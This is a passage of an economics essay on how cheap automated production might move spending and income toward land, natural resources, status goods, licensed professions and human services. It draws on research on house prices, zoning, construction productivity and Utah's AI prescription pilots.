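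| 63-fold | 4.0 → 0.7 | 6.0 → 9.3 |

Food and clothing took up a shrinking share of American budgets over the twentieth century, while housing's share rose. Turner expected the share spent on electronics to shrink too, because one person can use only so many phones and tablets. AI looks different so far, because spending on it has grown while its price has fallen sharply.

In this model, landowners can never receive all spending. In the example with 100 units, rent cannot exceed 100, or half of all spending, even if automated goods cost nothing. This limit exists because the model treats land only as something people enjoy. If factories and solar farms also need land, landowners can collect part of the price of automated goods. Song also leaves out new construction, migration and borrowing, and assumes that sellers charge no more than cost.

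With equal weights in the model, the share of land a person uses is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of the non-rent income left after buying automated goods. Someone who has an average share of that income but owns no land uses half as much land as the average person. Dividing land ownership equally usually makes access to land more equal, but it makes access less equal if the current landowners have little other income.

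### A fixed supply does not guarantee rent

Song also uses a model of computing power to show that rent can fall even when supply is fixed. In the model, no more chips can be made, but better software lets each chip do more. Customers want a fixed number of answers, which take both chips and other resources, and more of one can make up for less of the other. If each accounts for half of the cost, software that doubles productivity cuts the other resources needed by three-quarters, and the rent on the chips also falls by three-quarters. In Song's simulation, the rent falls from 64 to almost zero.

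In the other case, the chips set a hard limit on the number of answers, and customers want more than that. They bid against each other, so when the other costs of an answer fall, the chip owners collect the difference as rent, which rises from 446 to 607 in this simulation. The chip shortage since 2022 looks more like this case, but the first case would apply if efficiency gains outran demand.

Farmland has mostly behaved like the chips in the first case. Its area hardly grows, but better seeds, fertiliser and machines have made each hectare more productive, and people can eat only so much. City-centre land is closer to the second case, because technology can't create more land within a short walk of the centre, although taller buildings can fit more people there.

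### The share of income that goes to natural resources

English landowners did well for a time, as Ricardo's theory predicts. Farm rents roughly doubled during the wars with France between 1793 and 1815, when imports were hard to get and a growing population pushed up the price of wheat. Parliament then protected landowners with tariffs on foreign grain until 1846. From the 1870s, railways and steamships in effect added to England's supply of farmland by bringing in cheap wheat from the American prairies. The English price fell from about 55 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) to 23 in 1894, and farm rents fell by about 25%.

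The decline is much larger over a longer period. Rent on farmland made up roughly a fifth of English income in the mid-eighteenth century and now makes up well under 1 percent. Britain produces far more food than it did then, but the rest of the economy has grown much faster.

World figures are available only for recent decades. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, added up the income of owners of oil, gas, coal, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. It came to less than 5 percent of world income, a share that has fluctuated with the price of oil but shown no trend over 50 years. Over the same period, the world's population doubled and the stock of machines and buildings grew even faster, while the area of farmland and the catch of wild fish grew much more slowly.

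If natural resources were hard to replace, their share of income should have risen as they became scarcer relative to people and machines. A constant share implies a long-run elasticity of substitution of about one between natural resources and other inputs. As with energy, replacing resources is much harder from one year to the next.

Eden and Kuruc studied whether a larger population makes people richer or poorer, considering population sizes close to past ones. A thousandfold increase in robots would go far outside that range. The figure also leaves out city land, and including it would raise the share considerably.

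### House prices since 1870

House prices provide the best long record of city land values. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) tracks them in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, house prices hardly changed until the mid-twentieth century, although incomes had grown a great deal. Prices then rose steeply.

A house is a building on a piece of land, so the price of the land can be worked out from the price of the house and the cost of building it. Knoll and colleagues assumed that land accounts for half of a home's value, which gives

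$$\frac{\text{house price in 2012}}{\text{house price in 1950}} = (\text{rise in land price})^{0.5} \times (\text{rise in building cost})^{0.5}$$

Between 1950 and 2012, house prices rose 3.3-fold and building costs rose 1.5-fold. If land makes up half of a home's value, land prices must have risen about 7.5-fold, which accounts for 84 percent of the rise in house prices. That figure is 76 percent if land's share is a quarter and 92 percent if it is three-quarters. In the four countries where actual land prices were available for comparison, they closely followed the calculated ones.

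Land has also become a larger part of what a home is worth. In the United States it made up 13 percent of the value of housing in 1950 and 38 percent in 2010. In 2010 it made up 54 percent in Britain, 71 percent in Australia and 77 percent in Japan. Land's share is much lower for new American houses, because the buildings have not yet aged and builders mostly work where land is cheap.

The idea that cheaper goods push money into land fits this record only from about 1950. Machines also made many goods cheaper between 1870 and 1914, but land prices stayed flat. One likely reason is that railways and trams, and later cars, kept opening up land around cities. After most people had a car, transport improved more slowly and zoning rules limited building in many places, so it became harder to open up more land near large cities.

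Interest rates also affect the price of land, even when its rent doesn't change. If a plot earns $10,000 a year and its rent grows 2 percent a year, a buyer who could earn 5 percent elsewhere will pay $10,000 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or about $333,000. If the interest rate falls to 4 percent, the plot is worth $500,000, although its tenant pays the same rent. Interest rates fell for most of the 30 years before 2012, so land prices probably rose faster than rents.

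Full automation could reverse this. An earlier section paired 30 percent growth with a 31 percent interest rate. At that rate, the same plot would be worth only about $34,000 unless buyers also expected its rent to grow quickly. Land prices could therefore fall early in a robot boom even if rents were rising.

### Whether landowners would collect the gains

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, consider an economy in which machines can replace workers completely but production still needs natural resources. Investors keep building machines until the return on another one falls to the interest rate that savers require. Workers can then earn no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work. Once the return on machines has settled at that level, improvements in productivity raise neither that return nor wages,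 and all of the gain goes to the owners of natural resources.

Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to keep receiving a small share of income for a long time. They put the current share at about 5 percent, much lower than in the distant past. They argue that it would stay small because factories now have to be near workers with the right skills, whereas robot factories could go to the emptiest places on Earth, to international waters or into space. The share would "presumably" rise to 100 percent only as people approached the limits of technology and filled the world with solar panels and robot factories.

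Both forecasts can be right, because Korinek and Stiglitz describe what one machine or one acre earns, while Trammell and Patel describe the share of income that all resource owners receive together. Suppose resources always receive 5 percent of income and output grows a hundredfold. Each acre then earns 100 times as much. Each robot earns the same as before, but there are 100 times as many robots, and their owners still receive 95 percent of all income. A family that kept its land would become very rich, but landowners as a group would receive no larger a share of income than they do today.

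Goods would therefore become very cheap relative to land, even if land stayed a small part of the economy. An acre would rent for 100 times as many loaves of bread.

The elasticity of substitution determines whether the share stays at 5 percent. The earlier formula for a fixed supply of energy also applies to all natural resources together. The table starts from a share of 5 percent and multiplies everything except natural resources.

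| Elasticity of substitution | Everything else 10 times as large | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% | 99.8% |

If everything else grew by 30 percent a year, it would be 100 times as large after 18 years and 10,000 times as large after 35. At 3 percent a year, the first hundredfold increase would take more than 150 years. "A long time" in Trammell and Patel's forecast could therefore mean centuries or a couple of decades.

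The historical record is not enough to determine which row applies. Suppose that since 1970 machines and labour had tripled relative to natural resources, and that the elasticity was 0.8. Resource owners' share would have risen from 4 percent to only 5.2 percent, and swings in the price of oil could easily hide a change that small. An elasticity of 0.5 would have raised it to 11 percent, a change large enough to notice. So a rapid rise to dominance by resource owners looks unlikely over the first tenfold expansion, but the data provide little evidence about a thousandfold one.

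Korinek and Stiglitz also describe how AI could lower the income of resource owners. If AI helps factories and power stations use less oil or metal, the owners receive a smaller share of a larger total output. If their share fell from 5 to 4 percent, output would have to grow by 25 percent for their income to recover. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that countries that depend on raw material exports could become poorer even as the world became richer.

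Research may not keep saving resources at the same pace. But if companies direct it at whatever limits their production, as Coey argued about weak links, they would try to save land or copper once those became the most expensive inputs. This makes an elasticity near one more plausible over long periods than in any single decade.

### What could weaken the value of city land

Trammell and Patel think ordinary houses will lose value. They say most of a house's value comes from the building itself, which robots could replace with a better one, or from living near other people, and they expect both to matter less. The median American house sells for about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

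The claim that automation would make buildings cheaper is easier to defend than claims about the price of land. Take a $400,000 house whose land accounts for 38 percent of its value, or $152,000. If robots could put up the same building for a tenth of the cost, the house would be worth about $177,000, assuming the price of the land stayed the same. If buyers kept paying $400,000 because they had no better use for the money, the land would rise to about $375,000. The first outcome is more likely in a town surrounded by open fields, and the second in a city where the sea or the city's own land-use rules limit building.

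Cheap construction would also help people share land. Ten flats on that $152,000 plot would each need $15,200 worth of land. Tall buildings cost more per square metre than low ones because they need deeper foundations, more steel, and lifts, but robots could reduce that extra cost. If the city allowed it, a few good locations could then hold many more people.

The claim about living near other people is harder to judge. When many office workers started working from home in 2020, rents fell in central New York and San Francisco and rose in suburbs and smaller cities. By 2024 about a fifth of American office space was empty. Yet national house prices rose sharply, partly because people who worked at home wanted more room. Less commuting shifted the demand for land to other places more than it reduced it.

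Retired people may be a better guide than workers to where people would live under full automation, since they have no job to live near. Some move to where land is cheap, but many others stay close to their grandchildren or pay a great deal to live by the sea, and few choose remote places like central Montana. Without jobs, the most expensive places might change, but people would probably still pay much more for some places than for others.

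If robots made most houses cheap, the change would be hardest on people whose savings are in an ordinary house. According to Trammell and Patel, the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate and own only about 1 percent of the public company shares held by households. These families would have cheaper housing, but their own homes would be worth less. The owners of the world's most beautiful beach would see their property rise in value, because robots could build any number of houses but fit only a few on that beach.

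## Status goods and work valued because a person did it

A house on the world's most beautiful beach costs a lot partly because most people cannot have one. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods. An economy can keep making more bread and radios as it becomes more productive, but it cannot give everyone a senior job or keep a country road quiet once everyone drives on it.

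An opera example in *Priority and Position* shows why producing more does not make status goods less scarce. The soprano Maria Callas demanded that every opera house pay her one dollar more than its second-highest paid singer. If a rival had made the same demand, no opera house, however rich, could have satisfied both, because each fee would have had to be a dollar higher than the other.

The American economist Robert Frank defined positional goods more broadly in 1985, in *Choosing the Right Pond* and a related article, as goods whose value depends strongly on how they compare with what other people have. However many houses builders supply, no more than half can be bigger than the median. According to Legal Planet's *The environment as a non positional good* (2010), people would rather have a $300,000 house in a city where the median is $200,000 than a $400,000 house where the median is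 $600,000. Envy is one possible reason. Another is that houses near better schools usually cost more, so parents who want a better school than average need a more expensive house than average.

In a 1998 survey of 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested which goods are positional, meaning that people value them by comparison with what others have. One question offered a choice between earning $50,000 while everyone else earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while everyone else earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the first option, giving up half of their purchasing power to be ahead. Relative standing mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for vacation time. Later surveys in Costa Rica and Sweden also found that relative standing matters more for cars than for time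 off. Because the choices were hypothetical, these surveys are better evidence about which goods are positional than about what people would pay for them.

Competition for status can also use up resources that are scarce for other reasons. If every household doubled the size of its house to get ahead of the neighbours, nobody's rank would change, but the houses would take roughly twice as much energy and material to build.

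### Rank, originals and personal service

The effect of automation on the price of a positional good depends on what limits its supply.

Some goods stay scarce because they depend on rank. A race has one winner, and a city has one apartment with the best view. Robots could build the apartment for very little, but most of its price pays for the view. Machines that outperform people do not necessarily replace them in competitions. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still follow championships between human players.

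An original Vermeer is scarce because only Vermeer could paint one, and a limited edition is scarce because the seller chooses to stop making it. Adler (2023), in *Artificial Authenticity*, asks why people pay so much for originals when anyone can download or 3D-print an identical copy. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, note that limited-edition sneakers can carry markups of 800 to 1,000 percent over similar pairs, and that luxury brands have burned undamaged stock to keep their products exclusive. Cheaper manufacturing would do little to lower such prices, because manufacturing accounts for only a small part of them.

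Other buyers want a person to provide the service, as with a priest or therapist, and would not accept a machine that did the job equally well. Restrepo's ceiling on wages, the cost of having a machine do the same work, does not apply to these services. Their supply can still grow, because more people can take up the work.

### Why spending might move to human work

In an essay about Starbucks and scarcity that MIT FutureTech published in April 2026, University of Chicago economist Alex Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and their money and jobs moved elsewhere. Imas expects the same to happen with everything AI can make. Spending would move to what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of what the buyer pays for. His examples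 include nursing, teaching, hospitality, crafts and live performance. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

Imas does not claim that workers will keep their present share of income, and he allows that a great deal of money may also go to land, energy and computing power. He thinks the outlook is more worrying for poor countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

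His argument depends on people wanting different things as they get richer. To support it he cites a study of structural change, which is the movement of workers and spending between farming, manufacturing and services. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, used data from 39 countries since the Second World War to separate the effect of rising incomes from the effect of changing prices. Apart from a constant for each country, their model is

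$$\log\frac{L_i}{L_m} = (1-\sigma)\log\frac{p_i}{p_m} + (1-\sigma)(\varepsilon_i-1)\log C$$

Here $L_i$ is employment in sector *i*, $L_m$ is employment in manufacturing, $p_i$ and $p_m are the prices of the two sectors' output, *C* is real consumption per person, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. $\varepsilon_i$ is above one if demand for the sector grows faster with income than demand for manufactured goods. The first term is the price effect and the second is the income effect. In the model, spending moves in proportion to employment.

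By this measure, price effects account for 27 percent of the shift between manufacturing and services within countries, and 2 percent of the shift between farming and manufacturing. Comin and colleagues attribute the rest, at least 73 percent in each case, to income. Imas's figure of over 75 percent matches the one in a 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues.

These are shares of the change that the model predicts, which is smaller than the actual change. Timo Boppart's earlier study of the United States found that prices and incomes contributed about equally. Boppart's method lets people become less responsive to the price of services as the economy grows, which gives prices a larger role. "Services" includes banking and phone contracts as well as haircuts, so a preference for services is not evidence that people want work done by a person.

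In a rich country the income effect may also be weak. Comin and colleagues estimate that the income elasticity of services in the Netherlands was 1.04 in 2000. If total spending doubled, a services share of 70 percent, for example, would rise to only 72 percent.

Relative prices may shift spending much more under full automation than they did in the past. Under one set of the study's estimates, with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ for services at 1.21, a tenfold rise in income would raise spending on services relative to manufactured goods by 27 percent, while a hundredfold rise in the relative price of services would raise it tenfold. The relative prices of whole sectors have seldom changed that much, but the relative price of an hour with a human teacher could if machines made nearly everything else. This strengthens Imas's conclusion, although it relies more on the Baumol effect than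 he does.

Continued spending on human work also depends on machines being poor substitutes for people. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between a tailor's shirts and factory shirts is 2. If the tailor's shirts become 100 times more expensive relative to factory shirts, the ratio of spending on them to spending on factory shirts falls to a hundredth of its earlier level. Something like this happened to most tailors in the last two centuries. Imas replies that households chose the cheap shirt because they were poor, and that people may return to handmade goods once they have all the factory goods they want.

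### Experiments on exclusivity

Imas also argues that the demand for exclusive goods is hard to satisfy, because people want them more when others cannot have them. He and Kristof Madarász represent this with a simple formula. If *v* is what the object itself is worth to a buyer, and *u* is what it is worth to someone who wants it more but cannot have it, the buyer will pay

$$v + \alpha\,(u - v)$$

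where *α* measures how much the buyer enjoys having what the other person wants. They estimate *α* at about 0.9 in one experiment, though they warn against putting much weight on the number. A T-shirt worth $3 to the buyer would then be worth $4.80 if someone who valued it at $5 were shut out. If nobody else wanted it more than the buyer did, shutting people out would add nothing.

Imas and Madarász ran four experiments with real money. They chose the people to exclude at random and told participants so.

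| Participants | Object | How exclusion worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118, in a laboratory | T-shirt, available to anyone who bid enough | Die rolls shut out one to three people in groups of four to eight | Median offer rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| 274, in a laboratory | One T-shirt per group, sold by auction | Same | Four bidders left from a group of six bid nearly 60% more than six bidders with nobody shut out |
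| 446, online | Print of a painting | Coin tosses could shut out one, two or three other people | Average offer rose by 68 cents, from $3.67, when three people rather than one might lose their chance |
| 100, online | The same print | 40 of the 100 lost their chance to buy | Median offer rose from $4 to $6 |

In the third experiment, offers rose unless participants knew that the others wanted the print less than they did. In the auctions, excluding the people who liked the T-shirt least had much less effect than excluding people at random. These results make it unlikely that participants simply took scarcity as a sign of quality.

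Imas's essay describes the effect as roughly doubling what people would pay. The median did roughly double in the paper's first experiment, but the average rose by nearly 50 percent, and in the last experiment the median rose by 50 percent. The effect also varied between people in the third experiment, where 51 percent offered more as exclusion increased, 29 percent did not change their offer, and 20 percent offered less.

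In the last experiment, shutting out 40 percent of buyers would have raised a seller's profit only if each print cost at least $2 to make. Suppose a seller can sell 50 prints at $5, or 30 at $7 after shutting some buyers out. If a print costs $3 to make, the smaller edition earns $120 and the larger one $100. If a print costs nothing to make, the smaller edition earns $210 and the larger one $250. Very low production costs therefore give some sellers a reason to sell to everyone, although Imas and Madarász's theory implies that shutting out a small enough fraction of buyers would still raise profit.

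In newer work with Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid for physical art prints and varied how much AI involvement the description mentioned. When there was only one copy instead of many, human-made prints gained 44 percent in value and AI-made prints gained 21 percent. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI makes as something it could make again. The essay doesn't give the number of bidders or the size of their bids, so it is hard to judge how precise the two percentages are.

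### What happens to the prices

A good in fixed supply goes to whoever will pay the most, and its price depends on how much the next-highest bidder would have paid. Suppose the two richest households in a city earn $10 million and $6 million a year, and each would spend up to a fifth of its income to live in the apartment with the best view. The richest household gets it for just over $1.2 million a year. If both households own robots and automation triples their incomes, the rent rises to about $3.6 million. For a household that still earns $100,000, a year's rent there rises from about 12 years' income to 36.

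The rent can also rise while incomes stay the same if other goods get cheaper and rich households use the savings to bid for the view, as the households in the first section did for homes.

Art prices can rise when the richest people receive a larger share of income, even if average incomes don't grow. Using long-run British records, William Goetzmann, Luc Renneboog and Christophe Spaenjers found in 2011 that art prices rose by about 14 percent when the share of total income going to the richest 0.1 percent rose by one percentage point.

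Art and luxury goods are still a small part of the economy. Worldwide art sales are about $60 billion a year, and sales of luxury clothes, bags, watches and jewellery are about $400 billion. Together that is less than half a percent of world output, although the figure leaves out expensive homes. If spending on status is to absorb much of what people save as other goods get cheaper, most of it will have to go to housing or human services.

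### Whether people will keep paying for human work

In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a study with a similar finding. Survey answers may not match what people buy, and both results assume that buyers know who made the work.

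Buyers often cannot tell whether a person made a work. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of the 11,123 participants. The typical reader got 60 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were AI-made. Among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent still chose an AI-made favourite. People judged their own favourite human-made 77 percent of the time, while other readers judged the same pictures human-made 55 percent of the time.

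People who like a picture tend to believe that a person made it, whether or not one did. Unless buyers can check, sellers can pass off AI pictures as human work and charge more for them. A higher price for human work would depend on trusted proof of who made it, and Imas lists certifying this as one of the jobs that might grow.

*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports experiments in which researchers varied the labels on 28 pictures, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half made by AI in similar styles. According to Columbia Business School, participants valued art labeled as AI-made 62 percent less, but only when they saw it beside art labeled as human-made. The discount may therefore be a poor guide to how much someone would value a picture they see alone and want to hang on a wall. People valued a work less even if the label said that AI had only helped a human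 artist.

Many people who buy images do not care who made them. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines the effects of allowing AI-made work on an online image marketplace. Variety and sales rose, and human producers faced much stronger competition. The sample covered more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 producers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, and typical buyers needed a picture for a blog post or a business pamphlet. These buyers spent real money, so their choices are better evidence than a survey, but they are weak evidence of how someone would choose a nurse for a parent.

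Services may also lose their human element if people get used to machines providing them. Beginning in the late 1920s, films with recorded sound put most American cinema orchestras out of work within a few years, although audiences had presumably enjoyed the live music. Someone who grows up with a patient AI tutor might see a human one as an odd luxury, or might want one all the more. The T-shirt and print experiments do not settle this, because they measured one-time offers of a few dollars for objects. Sneaker markups show that exclusivity can matter for larger purchases, but some buyers expect to resell at a profit.

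Trammell, replying to the essay that MIT FutureTech published, objects to predicting the future from what rich people buy now. Imas points out that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Trammell accepts that the rich have always spent more on human performers than the poor. But people today are far richer than people in the Middle Ages, and they still spend almost none of their income on human performers. He thinks this is mostly because inventors kept creating new products that did not need a person. A medieval lord's spending on minstrels would have been a poor guide to what an American with the same purchasing power buys in 2026. AI would probably speed up the invention of new products, and the models Imas uses leave this out.

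New status goods are also easy to invent. Frank's title refers to people who choose a small pond so they can be a big fish in it, and every new sport or online game creates more top places. If status in one ranking becomes too expensive, people can look for it in another, which limits the price of status in any one of them. But a new ranking is worth little unless other people care about it. Sellers issued huge numbers of digital collectibles called NFTs in 2021, each with a guaranteed owner and a limited supply, and most lost nearly all their value over the next two years.

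Human services have a different weakness, because many more people could offer them. Suppose the 50 million Americans in education, care, hospitality and similar work were joined by everyone else in a workforce of 170 million. The hours on offer would be 3.4 times as large. The price of an hour, in terms of machine-made goods, is

$$\text{price of an hour} = \frac{\text{share of spending on human services} \times \text{total spending}}{\text{hours people work in them}}$$

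| Change, with all workers in human services | Price of an hour (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.3 |
| Total spending ten times as large, same share | 2.9 |
| Total spending ten times as large, share doubles | 5.9 |
| Total spending ten times as large, share falls to a fifth of today's | 0.6 |

With total spending ten times as large, human services would get cheaper than they are now only if their share of spending fell by about two-thirds. Such falls have happened before, as with spending on tailors. Human services would also get cheaper if displaced workers moved into them before incomes had grown much, which is likely if AI replaces office workers faster than the number of robots grows.

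Demand for these services also depends on who receives the income, because a customer has to spend time on a lesson, a massage or a dinner. Imas concedes that this limits how much people can use. If 100,000 owners of robots and land received nearly all income, each would have to find work for 1,700 people to employ the whole American workforce. If the income were spread widely, a teacher could pay a barber and a barber could pay a musician, and demand for people's time would be much larger.

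## Regulation, patents and market power

By law, only certain people can sell many of the services that people might keep buying from one another, such as nursing, teaching and legal advice. Such laws can hold prices above cost even when machines do all the work, and so can a lack of competition. How far prices fall depends on which of these obstacles applies.

### One falling cost, several prices

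Suppose a lawyer takes two hours to review a contract and her time costs $200 an hour, so a review costs $400. At that price, people in her city buy 1,000 reviews a year. They buy four times as many whenever the price halves (a price elasticity of demand of 2). Software then cuts the cost of a review to $40, and later to $4.

If anyone may sell reviews, competition brings the price down to $40 and then to $4. A monopolist, meaning a company with no rivals, charges whatever price earns it the most. When the elasticity *ε* is constant and above one, and the marginal cost is *c*, that price is

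$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}\,c$$

With a demand elasticity of 2, a monopolist always charges twice its marginal cost, so when that cost falls, its price falls by the same percentage as a competitive price would.

If the city instead sets a quota of 1,000 reviews a year and divides it among licence holders, people will still pay $400 for each review after the cost falls to $4. The licence holders then collect $396 of scarcity rent on every review.

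The city could instead require a lawyer to spend half an hour on each review, whatever the software can do. At $200 an hour, that adds $100 to each review, and the price can't fall below that. The lower price may attract more customers than the city's lawyers can serve. If lawyers can work only 2,000 hours a year, as they did at the start, they can approve 4,000 reviews, and the price settles at $200, where people want exactly that many. After paying $4 per review for the software, lawyers earn $392 an hour.

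| Who may sell | Price when the cost is $400 | $40 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | $400 | $40 | $4 |
| One company | $800 | $80 | $8 |
| Licence holders, 1,000 reviews in total | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Anyone who pays a lawyer for half an hour, with plenty of lawyers | $400 | $140 | $104 |
| The same, with only 2,000 lawyer-hours a year | $400 | $200 | $200 |

The monopolist's row depends on a 1% price increase always losing the same percentage of customers. If each $1 increase instead loses the same number of customers, and nobody will pay more than $1,200, the monopolist's best price is halfway between $1,200 and its cost. That price still starts at $800, but it falls only to $602 when the cost reaches $4.

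Markups also multiply along a supply chain. If three companies in a row each charge twice what they pay, the final price is eight times the original cost. In the robot example, a markup on robots would raise the price of a robot-hour just as the capital charge did.

### What land-use rules add to the price of a house

Housing takes a larger share of American spending than anything else, and local governments decide how many homes people may build and where. Gyourko and Krimmel (2021), in *The Impact of Local Residential Land Use Restrictions on Land Values*, estimated how much those decisions cost buyers. They split the price of a house into three parts:

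$$P = CC + qA + Z$$

*CC* is the cost of construction, *A* is the size of the plot, and *q* is what a homeowner would pay for one more square foot of garden. *Z* is the remainder, which economists call the zoning tax.

*Z* is based on the idea that homeowners would sell spare land that is worth more to a builder than to them. If they all did, the two values would become equal and *Z*, the gap between them, would be zero. A lasting gap suggests that a rule, such as a minimum plot size, prevents these sales. Gyourko and Krimmel measured the gap from prices that builders paid for vacant land in 24 metropolitan areas between 2013 and 2018. It was about $400,000 per quarter acre around San Francisco and close to zero in many inland cities.

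Glaeser and Gyourko (2025), in *America's Housing Supply Problem*, estimated the cost of building an ordinary 2,000-square-foot house in each area, including land and a normal profit. They then counted the neighbourhoods where the typical home sold for at least 20 percent more than that.

| Metropolitan area | Neighbourhoods priced at least 20% above cost, 1970 | 2023 | Zoning tax per quarter acre, 2013–18 |
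|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 5% | 93% | $150,000–$200,000 |
| Miami | 2% | 41% | $35,000–$40,000 |
| Atlanta | 7% | 32% | little or none |
| Phoenix | 1% | 30% | little or none |
| Dallas | 3% | 24% | little or none |
| Detroit | 2% | 3% | little or none |

Where a home sells for about what it costs to build, cheap robot builders would make it cheap. The gap between price and cost in Los Angeles is harder to remove. In the earlier example of a $400,000 house, cheaper construction could push up the price of the land if the city permitted no more homes. The zoning tax would rise in the same way, because it is the part of the price left after the other costs.

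Glaeser and Gyourko calculate that the United States would have 15 million more homes if its housing stock had grown as fast between 2000 and 2020 as in the 20 years before. They think land-use rules are the most natural explanation for the slowdown, although they do not prove it. Building costs, which rose 25 percent faster than inflation over two decades, may account for about half of the national rise in house prices since 2000.

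### Why building has not become cheaper

Value added per American construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to Goolsbee and Syverson's *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2022). Manufacturing output per worker, by contrast, rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. Since 1970 the price of construction has nearly tripled relative to prices in general.

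Low investment, input costs and market power explain little of the decline in construction productivity. Construction companies invested slightly more than the rest of the economy, and their wages and materials became more expensive at about the usual rate. Their margins over cost averaged 1.6 percent and rose by less than 2 percentage points in 70 years. Faulty price statistics could explain part of the decline, but Goolsbee and Syverson also found that the number of houses built per worker was flat or falling.

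D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, blame the stagnation on rules that keep projects small. Homes built per worker rose rapidly between 1940 and 1970, when developers built whole suburbs at once, so homebuilding can become more productive. According to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* (2025), a summary of the same research, the largest 1 percent of projects supplied 37 percent of new homes in 1950–51 and 24 percent in 2018–19. Builders with more than 500 employees complete over four times as many homes per worker as the smallest ones. Some of that difference must come from good builders growing large. If half of it comes from size itself, American homebuilders as large as manufacturers would be about 60 percent more productive.

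A machine that assembles walls pays for itself over thousands of houses, so a builder who gets permission for six at a time has little use for one. Full automation would remove the wages from a small project, but the costs of design, equipment and approvals would still be spread over only a few homes.

### The case against blaming supply rules

The standard account predicts that rising incomes will raise house prices more and add fewer homes in cities where rules or mountains make building difficult. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) tested this in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*. Across US cities between 2000 and 2020, they found that the same growth in income went with the same growth in prices, homes and population, regardless of how difficult it was to build by the usual measures.

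San Francisco is usually contrasted with Houston, which has looser housing rules. House prices rose 2.4 percent a year after inflation in San Francisco and 1 percent in Houston. But income per person rose 2.2 percent and 0.83 percent a year, respectively, so prices grew slightly faster than incomes in both cities. Louie and colleagues conclude that loosening the rules may not make housing more affordable.

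The economist Salim Furth objected that a city's total income depends on how many homes it lets people build. Louie and colleagues reject this in *Response to Furth (2025)*, and they got the same results when they took income per person and population separately. A more serious limitation seems to be that their test compares cities, so it would miss rules that tightened nearly everywhere. Glaeser and Gyourko found something like this, with building in Atlanta, Phoenix and Miami slowing towards the low rates of Los Angeles and Detroit. The test also covers growth since 2000, whereas San Francisco's zoning tax concerns the level of prices, much of which predates 2000.

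In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for their critics, Louie and colleagues say a new technique that made construction much cheaper would lower prices and add homes. They also accept that rules can raise prices in particular neighbourhoods, and that the measures of regulation may be too noisy to detect real differences. Their evidence weakens the case that zoning reform would make San Francisco as cheap as Houston, but it gives no reason to doubt that robot builders would lower house prices wherever cities let them work.

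### Rules that require a person

Roughly a fifth of American workers need a licence for their job. In most states, only licensed lawyers may give legal advice. Child-care rules commonly require one adult for every three or four infants. American students can use federal aid for an online course only if instructors interact with them regularly. In 2017 the Education Department's inspector general said that Western Governors University, an online university, should repay $713 million because many of its courses had too little of this interaction. The department let the university keep the money, but the rule still discourages colleges from replacing teachers with software.

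Such rules remove Restrepo's ceiling on the price of human work, which is the cost of having a machine do it. Morris Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that a child's routine check-up cost 3 to 16 percent more in states that restricted nurse practitioners' work, with no sign of better health. That modest increase came from limiting competition between doctors and nurse practitioners, and the cost gap between a person and a nearly free machine would be far larger.

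Utah's approach to prescriptions shows how a government can loosen a rule of this kind in stages. Most states' laws assume that a licensed human writes each prescription, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an AI policy office that can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

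The office's agreement with Doctronic, a startup, began at the turn of 2026. Doctronic's software handles refills for 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers and ADHD drugs, if a human doctor wrote the original prescription (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). In April, Utah let another company, Legion Health, renew certain psychiatric drugs for $19 a month (PYMNTS, *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*).

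In October 2026 the state went further and let Nolla Health's software issue initial prescriptions for acne creams. The patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone, and the software chooses from a list of approved treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages below. The last column is an illustration that assumes each review takes three minutes of a physician's time, which costs $200 an hour.

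| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Cost of review per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before the patient gets it | $20 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One checks every case afterwards | $10 |
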